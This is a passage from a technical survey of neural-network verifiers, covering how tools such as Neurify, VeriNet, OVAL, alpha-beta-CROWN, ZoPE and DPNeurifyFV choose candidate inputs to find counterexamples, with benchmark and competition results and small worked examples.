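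Henriksen measured how much time the solver takes in VeriNet, a verifier that keeps Neurify's solver step and adds a gradient search from the solver's answer. Solving usually took less than 10% of the running time, but adding and removing constraints took close to 40% in some cases. Some sets of constraints caused long delays, so Brix and Noll stop the solver after 30 seconds and continue with the next split.

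The split constraints must also be correct. A neuron's input formula is exact only if earlier layers have introduced no relaxation error. Henriksen found that Neurify's code satisfied this condition in fully connected networks, where it split neurons in the earliest layers first. In the convolutional network, it skipped the early layers, and the constraints ignored the relaxation error from those layers. The solver could then search the wrong region, and if it wrongly found no solution, Neurify would report a false proof. Brix and Noll found that in two of 7,000 analyses, Neurify reported no counterexample although one existed. They attribute the errors they saw to bugs in general.

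### Counterexamples found

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on four MNIST networks with 100 images at each perturbation size and a limit of one hour per image. The table gives the number of images with a counterexample and, in brackets, the number left undecided.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Change per pixel up to 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48 | 15 (0) | 27 (0) | 29 (0) | 66 (0) | 96 (0) |
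| Fully connected | 100 | 0 (0) | 11 (0) | 26 (6) | 74 (17) | 83 (12) |
| Fully connected | 1,024 | 0 (4) | 4 (9) | 8 (13) | 6 (61) | 23 (50) |
| Convolutional | 4,804 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (12) | 9 (90) | 20 (80) |

On the network with 1,024 neurons, the number of counterexamples falls from 8 to 6 when the permitted change rises from 5 to 10. The larger box contains the smaller one and all of its counterexamples. If the images were the same at both sizes, Neurify missed at least two violations that it had found in the smaller boxes. Its bounds are looser on larger boxes, which makes spurious candidates more likely.

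The search succeeds more often again at still larger sizes. With changes of up to 25 on the convolutional network, Neurify found counterexamples for 55 images and left 45 undecided. Wang and colleagues explain that counterexamples eventually become so common that they are easy to find. On the same network, the sloped bounds without splitting decided no images at sizes of 10 or more.

They also tested a self-driving network with 10,276 ReLU neurons on ten images, counting a change of 30 degrees or more in the steering angle as a violation. Neurify found violations for two images when each pixel could change by up to 2, for seven when the limit was 5, and for all ten when it was 8.

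Three other networks classify Android apps from the Drebin dataset as malware or benign, and the property to verify was that adding permissions could not get malware classified as benign. One of the paper's tables swaps the safe and violated counts given in another. In the plausible version, the three networks have 21, 22 and 27 violations in 500 checks each. In the other, violations become rarer and proofs more common as the permitted changes grow, which is impossible if each larger set of changes includes the smaller ones.

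To compare Neurify with gradient search, Wang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 60 violated instances on the fully connected MNIST networks. The attack found counterexamples for 43% of them with 5 random starts, 46% with 10 and 47% with 20. Neurify had already solved all 60, so the experiment could not reveal any violations that the attack finds and Neurify misses.

Brix and Noll tested the effect of bounds on the search more cleanly by comparing two versions of Debona, one with Neurify's bounds and one with tighter lower bounds, on 1,000 MNIST images with changes of up to 10 per pixel. On the network with 1,024 neurons, the tighter bounds raised the number of proofs from 17 to 59 but reduced the number of counterexamples from 252 to 224. Brix and Noll suggest that the tighter bounds changed the order of the search, so that it would have reached some counterexamples only after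 the one-hour limit.

### Speedups over ReluVal and Reluplex

Neurify's best-known results are its running times on ACAS Xu. Wang and colleagues report that it was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal, and more than 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on eight of 15 properties. These comparisons combine safe and violated instances and reflect all the changes to the verifier.

Neurify's speedup over ReluVal varied widely even between violated instances. The time fell from 9,240 seconds to 564 on property 7, but only from 40 seconds to 33 on property 8. Property 1 became about 32 times as fast to check, and the choice of candidate could not have contributed to that because the networks satisfy the property, so there is no counterexample to find.

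On the fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal with the new sloped bounds but its old input splitting. This version settled 15% more cases on average than the original, and full Neurify settled up to 65% more. Neurify changes both the splitting and the choice of inputs to test, so the experiment does not show how much the solver's candidates contributed.

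## VeriNet (2020) and later tools: gradient search from a starting point

When Neurify's linear solver returns a spurious candidate, Neurify discards it and splits a neuron. VeriNet first runs a gradient search from that candidate, because an input that almost breaks the property may lie close to one that does. It splits a neuron only if the search fails. Many later verifiers also run gradient attacks, from various starting points.

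### VeriNet's bounds

VeriNet computes its bounds by error-based symbolic interval propagation, a method that the latest version of Neurify's code also used. Instead of an upper and a lower formula for each neuron, it keeps one formula and a list of errors. The formula q(x) gives the neuron's input on the assumption that every earlier unstable neuron follows its lower line. For each of those earlier neurons h, the verifier also stores an error E_h, the most that q(x) could change if h followed its upper line instead. The bounds are then

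upper bound = q(x) + the sum of all positive E_h

lower bound = q(x) + the sum of all negative E_h

VeriNet uses Neurify's two parallel lines for the ReLU, so each unstable neuron adds an error of −ul/(u − l). In the two-input example, where l = −3 and u = 1, the formula for the output is 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the error is 0.75. Their sum is 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2), the same upper bound as before.

VeriNet compares a wrong class t with the right class c by taking the difference between their formulas and the difference between their lists of errors, then adding up the positive entries in the error difference. An error that raises both scores equally cancels. The errors are constants, so they raise the bound by the same amount everywhere in the box, and only the formulas determine which input looks worst.

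### The search

VeriNet follows the same loop as Neurify until it tests the solver's answer. For each wrong class t, it calls the linear solver once to find an input at which the upper bound on t's lead over c is at least 0, then runs the network on every input the solver returns. If none of these is a real counterexample, it starts a gradient search from each one. If the searches also fail, it splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the output bounds.

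Each handwritten digit has nine wrong classes, so one round can provide up to nine starting points. If the solver rules out a class, VeriNet does not consider that class again when it splits the part further.

The search minimises the loss

L(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x),

which is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. This is the violation value for class t with its sign reversed, so x is a counterexample once L(x) falls below 0. VeriNet uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. After each step it clips the input, moving any variable that has left the box back to the nearest limit, and checks whether the result is a counterexample. It gives up after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the loss has almost stopped changing.

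### When the gradient is no help

A gradient search depends on the slope at its starting point. In the two-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with a limit of 0.5, f is 0 wherever x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, which is seven eighths of the box. A search that starts at the centre, (0, 0), has a gradient of zero there and never moves. In the remaining eighth the gradient is (1, 1), which leads to the counterexample at the corner. A search from one random input succeeds 12.5% of the time, compared with about 3% for testing a random input without a search. With 30 random starts, the chance of success rises to 98%.

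The solver's constraint, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, removes half of the box. If the solver returned a random input from the remaining half, the search would succeed 25% of the time. But the solver might return (1, −0.5), where the gradient is zero, and then the bound would not have helped the search.

Following the gradient can also lead away from a counterexample. The second network from the ReluVal section, g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 2), has a gradient of (−0.1, 0) at the centre, so following it lowers x₁ to −1, while the counterexample is at (1, 1).

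The symbolic maximiser, (1, 1) in both networks, would need no search. Even a spurious maximiser is a distinctive starting point, because every input variable is already at the limit that maximises the bound. If the network's slope in a variable has the same sign as the bound's, the gradient step points out of the box and clipping cancels it. The search therefore begins by moving only the variables for which the bound's slope has the wrong sign.

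### VeriNet against Neurify

Henriksen compared the two verifiers on three fully connected MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15, and the time limit was one hour per image. Of 1,350 cases, 810 were safe and 453 violated, and both tools timed out on 81. Henriksen excluded the remaining six, on which Neurify kept running past the limit.

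VeriNet found a counterexample in all 453 violated cases, each in under a second, while Neurify timed out on several. VeriNet had to split a neuron in only one of these cases, so Henriksen credits almost all of the speedup on violated cases to the gradient search.

That speedup was a factor of 4,068 in total running time, counting each Neurify timeout as 3,600 seconds. A timeout on a case that VeriNet solves in a second or less gives a ratio of at least 3,600, so a few such cases largely determine the total. The factor also depends on the time limit, and it gives little idea of the speedup on a typical violated case.

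On the convolutional network with 4,804 neurons, the difference was smaller. Each row covers 50 images.

| Change per pixel up to | Violations found by VeriNet | Violations found by Neurify | Undecided by VeriNet | Undecided by Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 43 | 45 |
| 15 | 19 | 12 | 31 | 38 |

Neurify stopped with an error, instead of reaching the time limit, on all its undecided images from size 5 upwards. It also skipped the convolutional layers when it chose neurons to split, whereas VeriNet could split neurons in any layer. Some of the seven extra violations VeriNet found at size 15 may have come from better splitting rather than from the gradient search.

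VeriNet also ran on a 56,384-neuron network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Neurify could not check this network. With changes of up to 0.5, VeriNet found violations for 13 of 50 images and left 37 undecided. With changes of up to 1, it found violations for 23.

### Did the starting point matter?

The experiments on fully connected networks show that adding a gradient search to Neurify's method helps a great deal. They do not show that the search needs to start from the solver's input, because Henriksen did not run the same search from random inputs or from the centre of the box. VeriNet split a neuron in only one of the 453 cases, so an ordinary gradient attack run before computing any bounds might have found counterexamples in most of the others.

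For an image classifier, the centre of the box is usually the original image, which the network classifies correctly, so testing it won't produce a counterexample. Splitting neurons leaves the box unchanged, so a verifier that followed ReluVal's rule would test the same image in every subproblem. The centre could still serve as the start of a gradient search.

The evidence on whether the solver's inputs are better starting points than random ones is indirect. In Neurify's comparison on fully connected MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack, started from random inputs, missed more than half of the violations. VeriNet's search, which starts from the solver's inputs, had a perfect score on the same family of networks. The starting points might explain the difference, but the two searches also used different loss functions, stopping rules and test cases.

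More recent results suggest instead that a good gradient attack needs little help from bounds on networks like those in the CORA benchmark, a set of fully connected image classifiers. SuperSimple runs its gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), before it computes any bounds, so its starting points cannot depend on them. PGD repeatedly steps in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, then moves the input back into the permitted region. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, SuperSimple found 126 violations on CORA, and no tool found more than 127.

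### OVAL: using the bound's worst input as a test and as a start

OVAL is a branch-and-bound framework that splits neurons. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used it to verify image classifiers in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), and searched for counterexamples by repeating a momentum gradient attack with various settings. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that also uses the bounds.

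OVAL first runs 40 steps of PGD. If branch and bound is needed, it evaluates the network on each subproblem at the symbolic maximiser, the input that concretises the bound. It then starts a 500-step momentum attack from some of these inputs and some random ones. It repeats the attack with random step sizes and momentum settings, and stops early if success looks unlikely.

The momentum attack keeps a running direction g and updates it at every step:

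g ← μg + ∇v(x)/‖∇v(x)‖₁

x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

Here ∇v(x) is the gradient of the violation value, μ is the share of the previous direction that the search keeps, and α is the step size. The division stops a single steep gradient from dominating. Momentum can carry the search across a small dip or a short flat stretch where plain gradient ascent would stall. It does not help at the centre of the two-input example, because a search that starts where the gradient is zero has no earlier direction to follow.

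OVAL therefore tests the symbolic maximiser directly and also searches from it. De Palma and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples each method found, or whether the attack succeeded more often from inputs taken from the bound than from random ones. They wanted to compare ways of training networks, and for that they needed a strong search overall.

### Finding the maximiser after a neuron split

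After a neuron split, OVAL uses β-CROWN, a bounding method that adds each split constraint to the symbolic bound with an adjustable weight, so it does not need a linear solver, unlike Neurify. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced MN-BaB, which handles splits in the same way. The bound is still a linear function on a box, so the verifier can maximise it by setting each input to one of its limits. MN-BaB tests the resulting corner of the box.

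The Neurify section used the bound x₁ + 2x₂ on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, with the split constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A solver finds the maximum at (0, 1), where the bound is 2. With a weight β ≥ 0 on the constraint, the function becomes

x₁ + 2x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = (1 − β)x₁ + (2 − β)x₂ + β.

Wherever the constraint holds, the subtracted term is at most 0, so the new function is still a valid upper bound there. Its maximum over the box depends on β:

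| β | Function | Maximum over the box | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 0.9 | 0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 0.9 | 2.1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | x₂ + 1 | 2 | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) |
| 1.1 | −0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 1.1 | 2.1 | (−1, 1) |

The best weight, β = 1, gives the same bound as the solver but a different candidate. None of the corners in the table is the solver's candidate, (0, 1), and (1, 1) breaks the split constraint, so it belongs to the other part of the problem. This does not affect proofs. The corners are also valid candidates, because any input in the original box that violates the property is a counterexample, whichever part it belongs to. But they are no longer the inputs where the bound is worst within the part the verifier is examining, and a small change in β can move the candidate from one side of the box to the other.

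OVAL also uses the tested input to recognise parts that contain no inputs. It marks a part as infeasible if its upper bound is lower than the network's violation value at the tested input. The verifier can discard such a part whether or not it is empty. If the violation value is 0 or less, the upper bound is below 0, so the property holds on the part. If the violation value is positive, the tested input is a counterexample and the run ends.

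### α,β-CROWN and the branch-and-bound attack

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. It computes linear bounds on graphics processors, adjusts the slopes of its relaxations by gradient ascent, and handles neuron splits with β-CROWN. Its competition entry describes these methods in detail but not its search for counterexamples. Public releases of the tool have by default run PGD from random starts before branch and bound.

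The competition's running times fit that order. α,β-CROWN took 0.31 to 0.47 seconds on the first six violated ACAS Xu instances in the published list, and typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds on the safe instances around them. It therefore seems to find these counterexamples before doing the work a proof requires. SuperSimple's PGD missed three of the six, so α,β-CROWN's early search must differ from it, perhaps in the number of starts or the choice of loss.

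A gradient attack can still fail from every starting point. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a slower attack for such cases, which α,β-CROWN's developers built and included in the tool as an option. It searches through activation patterns, the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, instead of moving an input around the box. Once a pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the worst input that produces the pattern.

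There are far too many patterns to try them all, so the attack fixes neurons step by step and uses bounds to choose a limited number of the most promising partial patterns to pursue at a time. It also collects near misses from fast gradient attacks and uses their activation patterns to fix many neurons at once, which leaves a much smaller problem to search. With this attack, Zhang and colleagues found counterexamples on instances where attacks on the input had failed.

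This attack uses bounds to rank whole regions, whereas VeriNet and OVAL derive single inputs from them. Like Das and colleagues' search, the attack can drop a region because others look better, so it cannot prove a property. DRG-BaB (2026), by contrast, changes α,β-CROWN's splitting rule so that a failed candidate helps decide where to split.

### How the competition checks counterexamples

In 2026, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time or answered "unknown". Speed earned no bonus. To claim a violation, a tool had to submit the input that caused it.

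The organisers now require the submitted input to satisfy the limits of the box exactly. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the box. One tool could then prove a property on the original box while another found a violation just outside it, and both answers would count as correct. A gradient attack now has to clip its inputs exactly, because an input that rounding has pushed slightly over a limit no longer counts.

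Because of the penalty, a tool can lose many points by claiming violations without valid inputs. Agate had a bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for submission, and the organisers recorded 955 wrong results or missing counterexamples for it. It scored −97,530 points on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and 0 overall.

### How many violations the tools find

For most benchmarks, nobody knows how many instances are violated. Adding up the largest number of violations that any one tool found in each of the 24 main-track benchmarks gives a rough count of 1,183. The true number may be higher, so the shares below are upper limits.

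| Tool | Violations found | Share of 1,183 | Found outside safeNLP, of 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 99.9% | 520 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 98.1% | 499 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 92.4% | 433 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 85.1% | 345 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 84.4% | 425 |

SuperSimple found a striking number of violations for a tool that never splits anything, but most of them came from safeNLP. That benchmark has 662 of the 1,183 violations, and SuperSimple found all 662. They were not hard to find, since NNV, which starts by sampling, found 645. Outside safeNLP, SuperSimple found 66% of the violations, partly because it solved nothing on some benchmarks.

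Across the benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one instance, it found 81 fewer violations in total than the best tool for each benchmark. Of these, 45 were in SoundnessBench, 16 in SAT ReLU, nine in ACAS Xu, six in a benchmark on power grids, four in TinyImageNet and one in CORA. Outside SoundnessBench, very few of these misses were in image classifiers, the usual target of gradient attacks. SoundnessBench's designers hid some counterexamples from attacks such as PGD.

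ACAS Xu is an exception among the older benchmarks. SuperSimple found 38 of its 47 violations, SobolBox found 42, and five tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, found all 47. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, taking evenly spread samples and then applying numerical optimisation. Because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, sampling covers the box well enough to compete with gradients, as Das and colleagues' search had already suggested.

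The centre rule can fail badly on SAT ReLU. Each network encodes a logical formula, with one input between 0 and 1 for every variable in the formula. A violation requires one output to be at least 1 and another to be at most 0, and the second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. All the counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of the input box. The centre of a box is never a corner, however often a verifier bisects it, so testing centres can at best find a point that narrowly fails the violation condition but falls within the competition's output tolerance. The argument that bisection eventually surrounds a counterexample with other counterexamples does not apply here, because a violation value of exactly 0 counts as a violation. SuperSimple found 34 of the 50 violations and gave 14 wrong answers, while several tools found all 50.

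The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark round internal values to +1 or −1. This rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives a plain gradient attack no direction to search in. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations on this benchmark, Vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one, and no other tool found any.

Benchmark design also affects these comparisons. The vision transformer benchmark excludes every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and no tool found a violation among the remaining images. The power-grid benchmark uses only perturbation sizes at which a simple PGD attack failed. SuperSimple found no violations there, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six.

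On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT 7 and SuperSimple none. These results are the competition's clearest evidence that a verifier can find counterexamples that a standard gradient attack misses. However, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and the results do not separate violations found by stronger attacks from those found during branch and bound.

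## ZoPE (2021): the case for keeping the centre

ReluVal's designers gave no reason for testing the centre of each box. Three years later, Strong, Katz and colleagues (2021) gave one in *ZoPE*, after trying a gradient-based alternative that made little difference. ZoPE (Zonotope Propagation with Eagerness) is an optimiser for ReLU networks with few inputs. It computes the maximum violation value v\* to within a set tolerance, whereas a verifier only has to establish whether v\* is above 0. The argument for testing the centre is much stronger for optimisation than for verification.

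### Searching for the maximum

An optimiser finds how large or small a quantity can be. Strong and colleagues used ZoPE to find how much a compressed network's output can differ from the original's, and how closely an image generator can reproduce a given photograph.

The search is a form of branch and bound. Strong and colleagues describe it as a minimisation; with the sign reversed, it runs as follows:

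1. Take the part of the input box with the highest upper bound from a queue.
2. Cut it in half across its widest side.
3. Compute an upper bound for each half and put both halves in the queue.
4. Run the network at the centre of a part, and keep the highest violation value found so far.
5. Stop when the highest upper bound in the queue is within the tolerance of that value.

The difference between the two numbers in the last step is the optimality gap. Strong and colleagues mostly used a tolerance of 0.0001.

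The order of the queue matters because the upper bound for the whole box is the highest bound of any part in the queue, and only splitting that part can lower it. Parts whose bounds lie below the best value found so far never reach the front, so ZoPE in effect discards them.

The "eagerness" in the name means ZoPE spends little time on each bound and splits early. Strong and colleagues expect this to scale poorly to many inputs. They also tried a simple gradient-based rule for choosing where to split, and saw no improvement over splitting the widest side. ReluVal's smear rule had saved a lot of time, but that saving was measured against splitting the inputs in a fixed order.

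### Bounds from zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gε, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and every entry of ε lies between −1 and 1. The columns of G, called generators, are the directions in which the set extends from its centre. An input box is a zonotope with one generator per dimension.

A linear layer turns one zonotope into another without error, replacing c with Wc + b and G with WG. ZoPE handles an unstable neuron the same way as DeepZ, an earlier verifier. It encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, as Neurify does, and adds a generator for the width of the band between them.

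In the two-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs between −1 and 1, this gives the output

0.125 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.375ε₃.

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two inputs, and ε₃ accounts for the relaxation error. The maximum is 0.125 plus the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values, which is 1, the same upper bound as before. In general, a linear function a·y + b of the network's outputs y has this maximum over a zonotope:

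a·c + ‖Gᵀa‖₁ + b

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The paper prints this formula as the minimum, but the minimum needs a minus sign before the sum. Evaluating the formula takes very little time and no solver. The signs that produce the maximum also give a corner of the input box, here (1, 1). A later zonotope-based verifier uses this corner as a candidate, but ZoPE does not.

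### What the speedups measure

ZoPE's largest gains came on problems where this formula applies. On ACAS Xu property 1, Strong and colleagues report that it was about 25 times faster than the fastest of Marabou, nnenum and ERAN. On properties 2, 3 and 4, ZoPE was only competitive, because it sometimes has to solve a linear program for a part.

The ZoPE experiments ran every tool on a single core, although nnenum and ERAN use several by default. The ZoPE paper also notes that ERAN was slower than expected from its competition results. On some instances, ERAN found inputs within about a millionth of a violation, flagged them as possible counterexamples, and later stopped with a failure status.

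The other headline figure, a speedup of more than 85 times, comes from 25 optimisation problems on one larger network. That network combines an image generator, which produces views from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, with a controller that uses those images to steer. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two variables that alter the generated image. The task was to find the largest control effort in a given region.

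The baseline divided position and heading into a grid and used the commercial solver Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer program for each cell. A mixed-integer program represents the state of each unstable neuron with a 0-or-1 variable, so its answer is exact.

| Method | Total time for 25 problems (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program, 3 × 3 grid | 3,728 |
| Mixed-integer program, 5 × 5 grid | 1,171 |
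| Mixed-integer program, 10 × 10 grid | 1,610 |
| Mixed-integer program, 15 × 15 grid | 2,473 |
| ZoPE | 13.5 |

Both speedups come from comparing the whole of ZoPE, including its fast bounds and early splitting, with tools that work quite differently. Neither experiment changes the tested point while keeping the rest of ZoPE fixed. Property 1 also has no violated instances.

### The argument for the centre

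The optimality gap has two parts:

gap = (highest upper bound − v\*) + (v\* − best value found)

The first part of the error comes from loose bounds and the second from imperfect candidates, so a better candidate can reduce only the second. Strong and colleagues write that the error from the bounds is often larger, so a better candidate does little for the running time. They had tried choosing the point with a first-order method, which uses the gradient, but found "limited benefit" and kept the centre for simplicity.

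ZoPE's queue strengthens the case for keeping the centre. ZoPE uses the upper bounds to choose which part to split, and the widths of that part's sides to choose where to cut it. The tested points affect only when the search can stop. Even if ZoPE were given the best input at the start, it would still have to split every part whose upper bound exceeds v\* by more than the tolerance.

Once the bounds are tight, the centre's value can also get close to the maximum with fairly few more bisections. Suppose the maximum lies at a corner of a small box in which the network is linear. The upper bound there is exact, and the centre's value is below it by half the range of v over the box. With five inputs, it takes five bisections to halve every side, which also halves this gap, so 50 bisections reduce it about a thousandfold. That is a small addition if the search has already needed many thousands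 of bisections to tighten its bounds.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same first author, offers some indirect support. It compared gradient searches with exact optimisers on ACAS Xu networks and on networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Each of the three gradient methods had a median running time under 0.4 seconds. The best of them usually came close to the true maximum, though some of the differences were substantial. Exact answers took much longer. On 180 ACAS Xu problems with a two-hour limit, MIPVerify solved 90 in an average of 13 seconds, and the group's own MarabouOpt solved 97 in an average of more than ten minutes. The searches could often find a good input quickly, and most of the work was in proving that no better one existed.

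MarabouOpt does not test centres, however. It solves a linear relaxation of the network and tests the input at which the relaxation is largest.

The ZoPE paper gives little direct evidence for choosing the centre. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives figures for the first-order alternative, and Strong and colleagues do not say which method they used, how many steps it took or which problems they tried it on. "Limited benefit" could mean that the gradient search found no better points, or that better points saved some bisections but the time spent on gradients cancelled the gain. They leave the trade-off open, suggesting that adversarial attacks could do some local exploration at this step.

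### Closing the gap or stopping at a violation

Bunel and colleagues explain that an optimiser of this kind becomes a verifier with a small change: it starts with the best value found set to 0 and stops as soon as a tested input gives a higher value. The candidates therefore matter only on violated instances, where the first counterexample ends the search even if the upper bound is still far too high.

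Two small networks show how much this matters. The first is the two-input example, where the upper bound on the initial box already equals the maximum, so the bounds contribute nothing to the gap. The second has a single input x between 0 and 1 and computes

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1/3).

The network's output rises to a peak of 1/3 at x = 1/3 and then falls at the same rate. Repeated halving never cuts at 1/3, so a neuron is always unstable over the box around the peak. If that box has width w, its upper bound is w/9 above the true maximum, and the value at its centre is w/6 below it.

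The table gives the number of bisections each task needs if the search tests centres, and the number if it tests the true maximiser at the outset. No real rule can always find the maximiser that early, but the difference between the two counts is the most a better candidate could save.

| Network | Task | Testing centres | Testing the true maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | Find the maximum to within 0.0001 | 29 | 0 |
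| Two inputs | Find an input with f above 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| One input | Find the maximum to within 0.0001 | 12 | 11 |
| One input | Find an input with t above 0.3 | 3 | 0 |

The one-input network behaves as Strong and colleagues describe, with a perfect candidate saving the optimiser one bisection out of 12. In the two-input network, where the bound is exact from the start, a perfect candidate saves all 29. Their argument therefore depends on the bounds being loose near the maximum, which is a reasonable assumption for a network with hundreds of ReLU neurons but much less so for a small or nearly linear one. When the task is to find a violation, a perfect candidate removes all the splitting in both networks, however loose the bounds are.

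ZoPE itself can act as a verifier in this sense. Strong and colleagues explain that it can check ACAS Xu properties 2, 3 and 4 by minimising the distance between the network's output and the set of forbidden outputs. Distances can't be negative, so if the output at one centre is forbidden, its distance of 0 is the minimum and the gap closes immediately. On the violated instances of these properties, a better candidate could therefore have ended the search early, even with loose bounds.

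The paper's other formulation uses an indicator function, which is 0 for a forbidden output and infinite for any other. This function has no slope on either side of the boundary, so it would not help a first-order method. The paper's negative result would mean little for verification if it came from problems of that form or from property 1.

Kern and colleagues later timed ZoPE and reported violated and safe instances separately. They ran it on properties 1 to 4, again on a single thread, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance.

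| Tool | Violated instances solved | Average time (seconds) | Safe instances solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoPE | 44 | 1.9 | 132 | 0.9 |
| nnenum | 44 | 2.6 | 131 | 7.1 |

ZoPE was more than seven times as fast as nnenum on the average safe instance, but only 1.4 times as fast on the average violated one. It took about twice as long to find a counterexample as to complete a proof, whereas nnenum found counterexamples faster than it completed proofs. Either slow discovery by the centre rule or the mix of properties could explain this result, since a third of the safe instances come from property 1, where ZoPE's bounds take the least computation. When Kern and colleagues replaced the centre in a verifier built on ZoPE's code, the time on violated instances roughly halved and the time on safe ones barely changed.

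## DPNeurifyFV (2022): testing the input that maximises the symbolic bound

ZoPE tests the centre of each box, although its bounds identify a corner. Kern and colleagues presented DPNeurifyFV, which tests the corner, at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference in 2022. They built it on ZoPE's search code, so it also splits the input box and suits networks with few inputs. They also changed how the verifier computes its bounds and where it cuts the box. The name refers to Neurify, to fresh variables (explained below) and to DeepPoly, an earlier verifier whose linear bounds on ReLU the tool uses.

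### The rule

Suppose the symbolic upper bound on the violation value in the current box is

u₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ.

DPNeurifyFV sets each xᵢ to its upper limit if uᵢ is positive and to its lower limit if uᵢ is negative, then runs the network on the resulting input. If uᵢ is 0, both limits give the same bound.

Kern and colleagues derived the rule from Neurify's linear program, which reduces to the symbolic bound on the box when no neurons are split. They also rely on the assumption they see behind Neurify's candidates, that if the relaxation is tight, the input that is worst according to the bound should be bad for the real network too.

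Choosing this input takes no extra computation, because concretisation already makes these settings. The verifier must still run the network once, as it would for the centre. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications. Computing the bounds takes at least 12 times as many, because each weight multiplies two formulas, each with six numbers (one per input, plus a constant). Testing any single input therefore takes little computation compared with computing the bounds.

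In the two-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the property f ≤ 0.5, the upper bound on f over the first box is 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2). Subtracting 0.5 gives the bound on the violation value:

v(x) ≤ 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂.

Both coefficients are positive, so the rule selects (1, 1). At that point f is 1 and v is 0.5, so the first test finds a counterexample without bisecting the box, whereas the centre rule needed five bisections. The symbolic maximiser works well here because the neuron's input reaches its upper limit at (1, 1), where the straight line meets the ReLU and the relaxation gap is zero. In a deeper network, the gaps of many neurons add up, and they may not all be zero at the same input.

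Even an ideal candidate can't settle a safe instance. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) use a small network to show how input splitting can fail. The network computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, as x + ReLU(y − x), and the output must not exceed 1. On the first box, the upper bound is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). The network's actual output is also at its maximum there, but that maximum is exactly 1, which the property allows. However often a verifier bisects the box along its sides, the part around (1, 1) keeps an unstable neuron and an upper bound above 1, so the search never ends. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that DPNeurifyFV is not complete, meaning that it isn't guaranteed to settle every instance even with unlimited time.

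### Straight lines for unstable neurons

The symbolic maximiser is useful only if the bound rises and falls across the box in roughly the same way as the network's output. DPNeurifyFV combines two existing methods to keep its linear bounds close to the ReLU.

DPNeurifyFV takes separate relaxations from Neurify, which set the upper line using the range of a neuron's upper formula U(x) and the lower line using the range of its lower formula L(x).

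As in DeepPoly, the lower line is either 0 or L(x), whichever encloses less area. If L(x) ranges from −3 to 1, the negative side is longer and the lower bound is 0, whereas Neurify would use 0.25 · L(x). If L(x) ranges from −1 to 3, the lower bound is L(x). ZoPE could not use these lines, because its zonotopes require the upper and lower lines to be parallel.

The choice of lower line can change the candidate. When a neuron reduces the violation value, its lower line enters the upper bound on v. If that line is 0, the neuron drops out of the bound, and an input that matters only through this neuron does not affect which corner the verifier tests. If the line is L(x), the input affects that choice through its full coefficient in L(x).

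### Fresh variables

Symbolic bounds have another weakness that remains even with good lines for single neurons. When several later neurons depend on the same unstable neuron, the bound can use that neuron's upper line in one place and its lower line in another, although the neuron has only one value at any given input.

This can send the symbolic maximiser to the wrong end of the box. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Its first hidden neuron is h = ReLU(x), with the bounds

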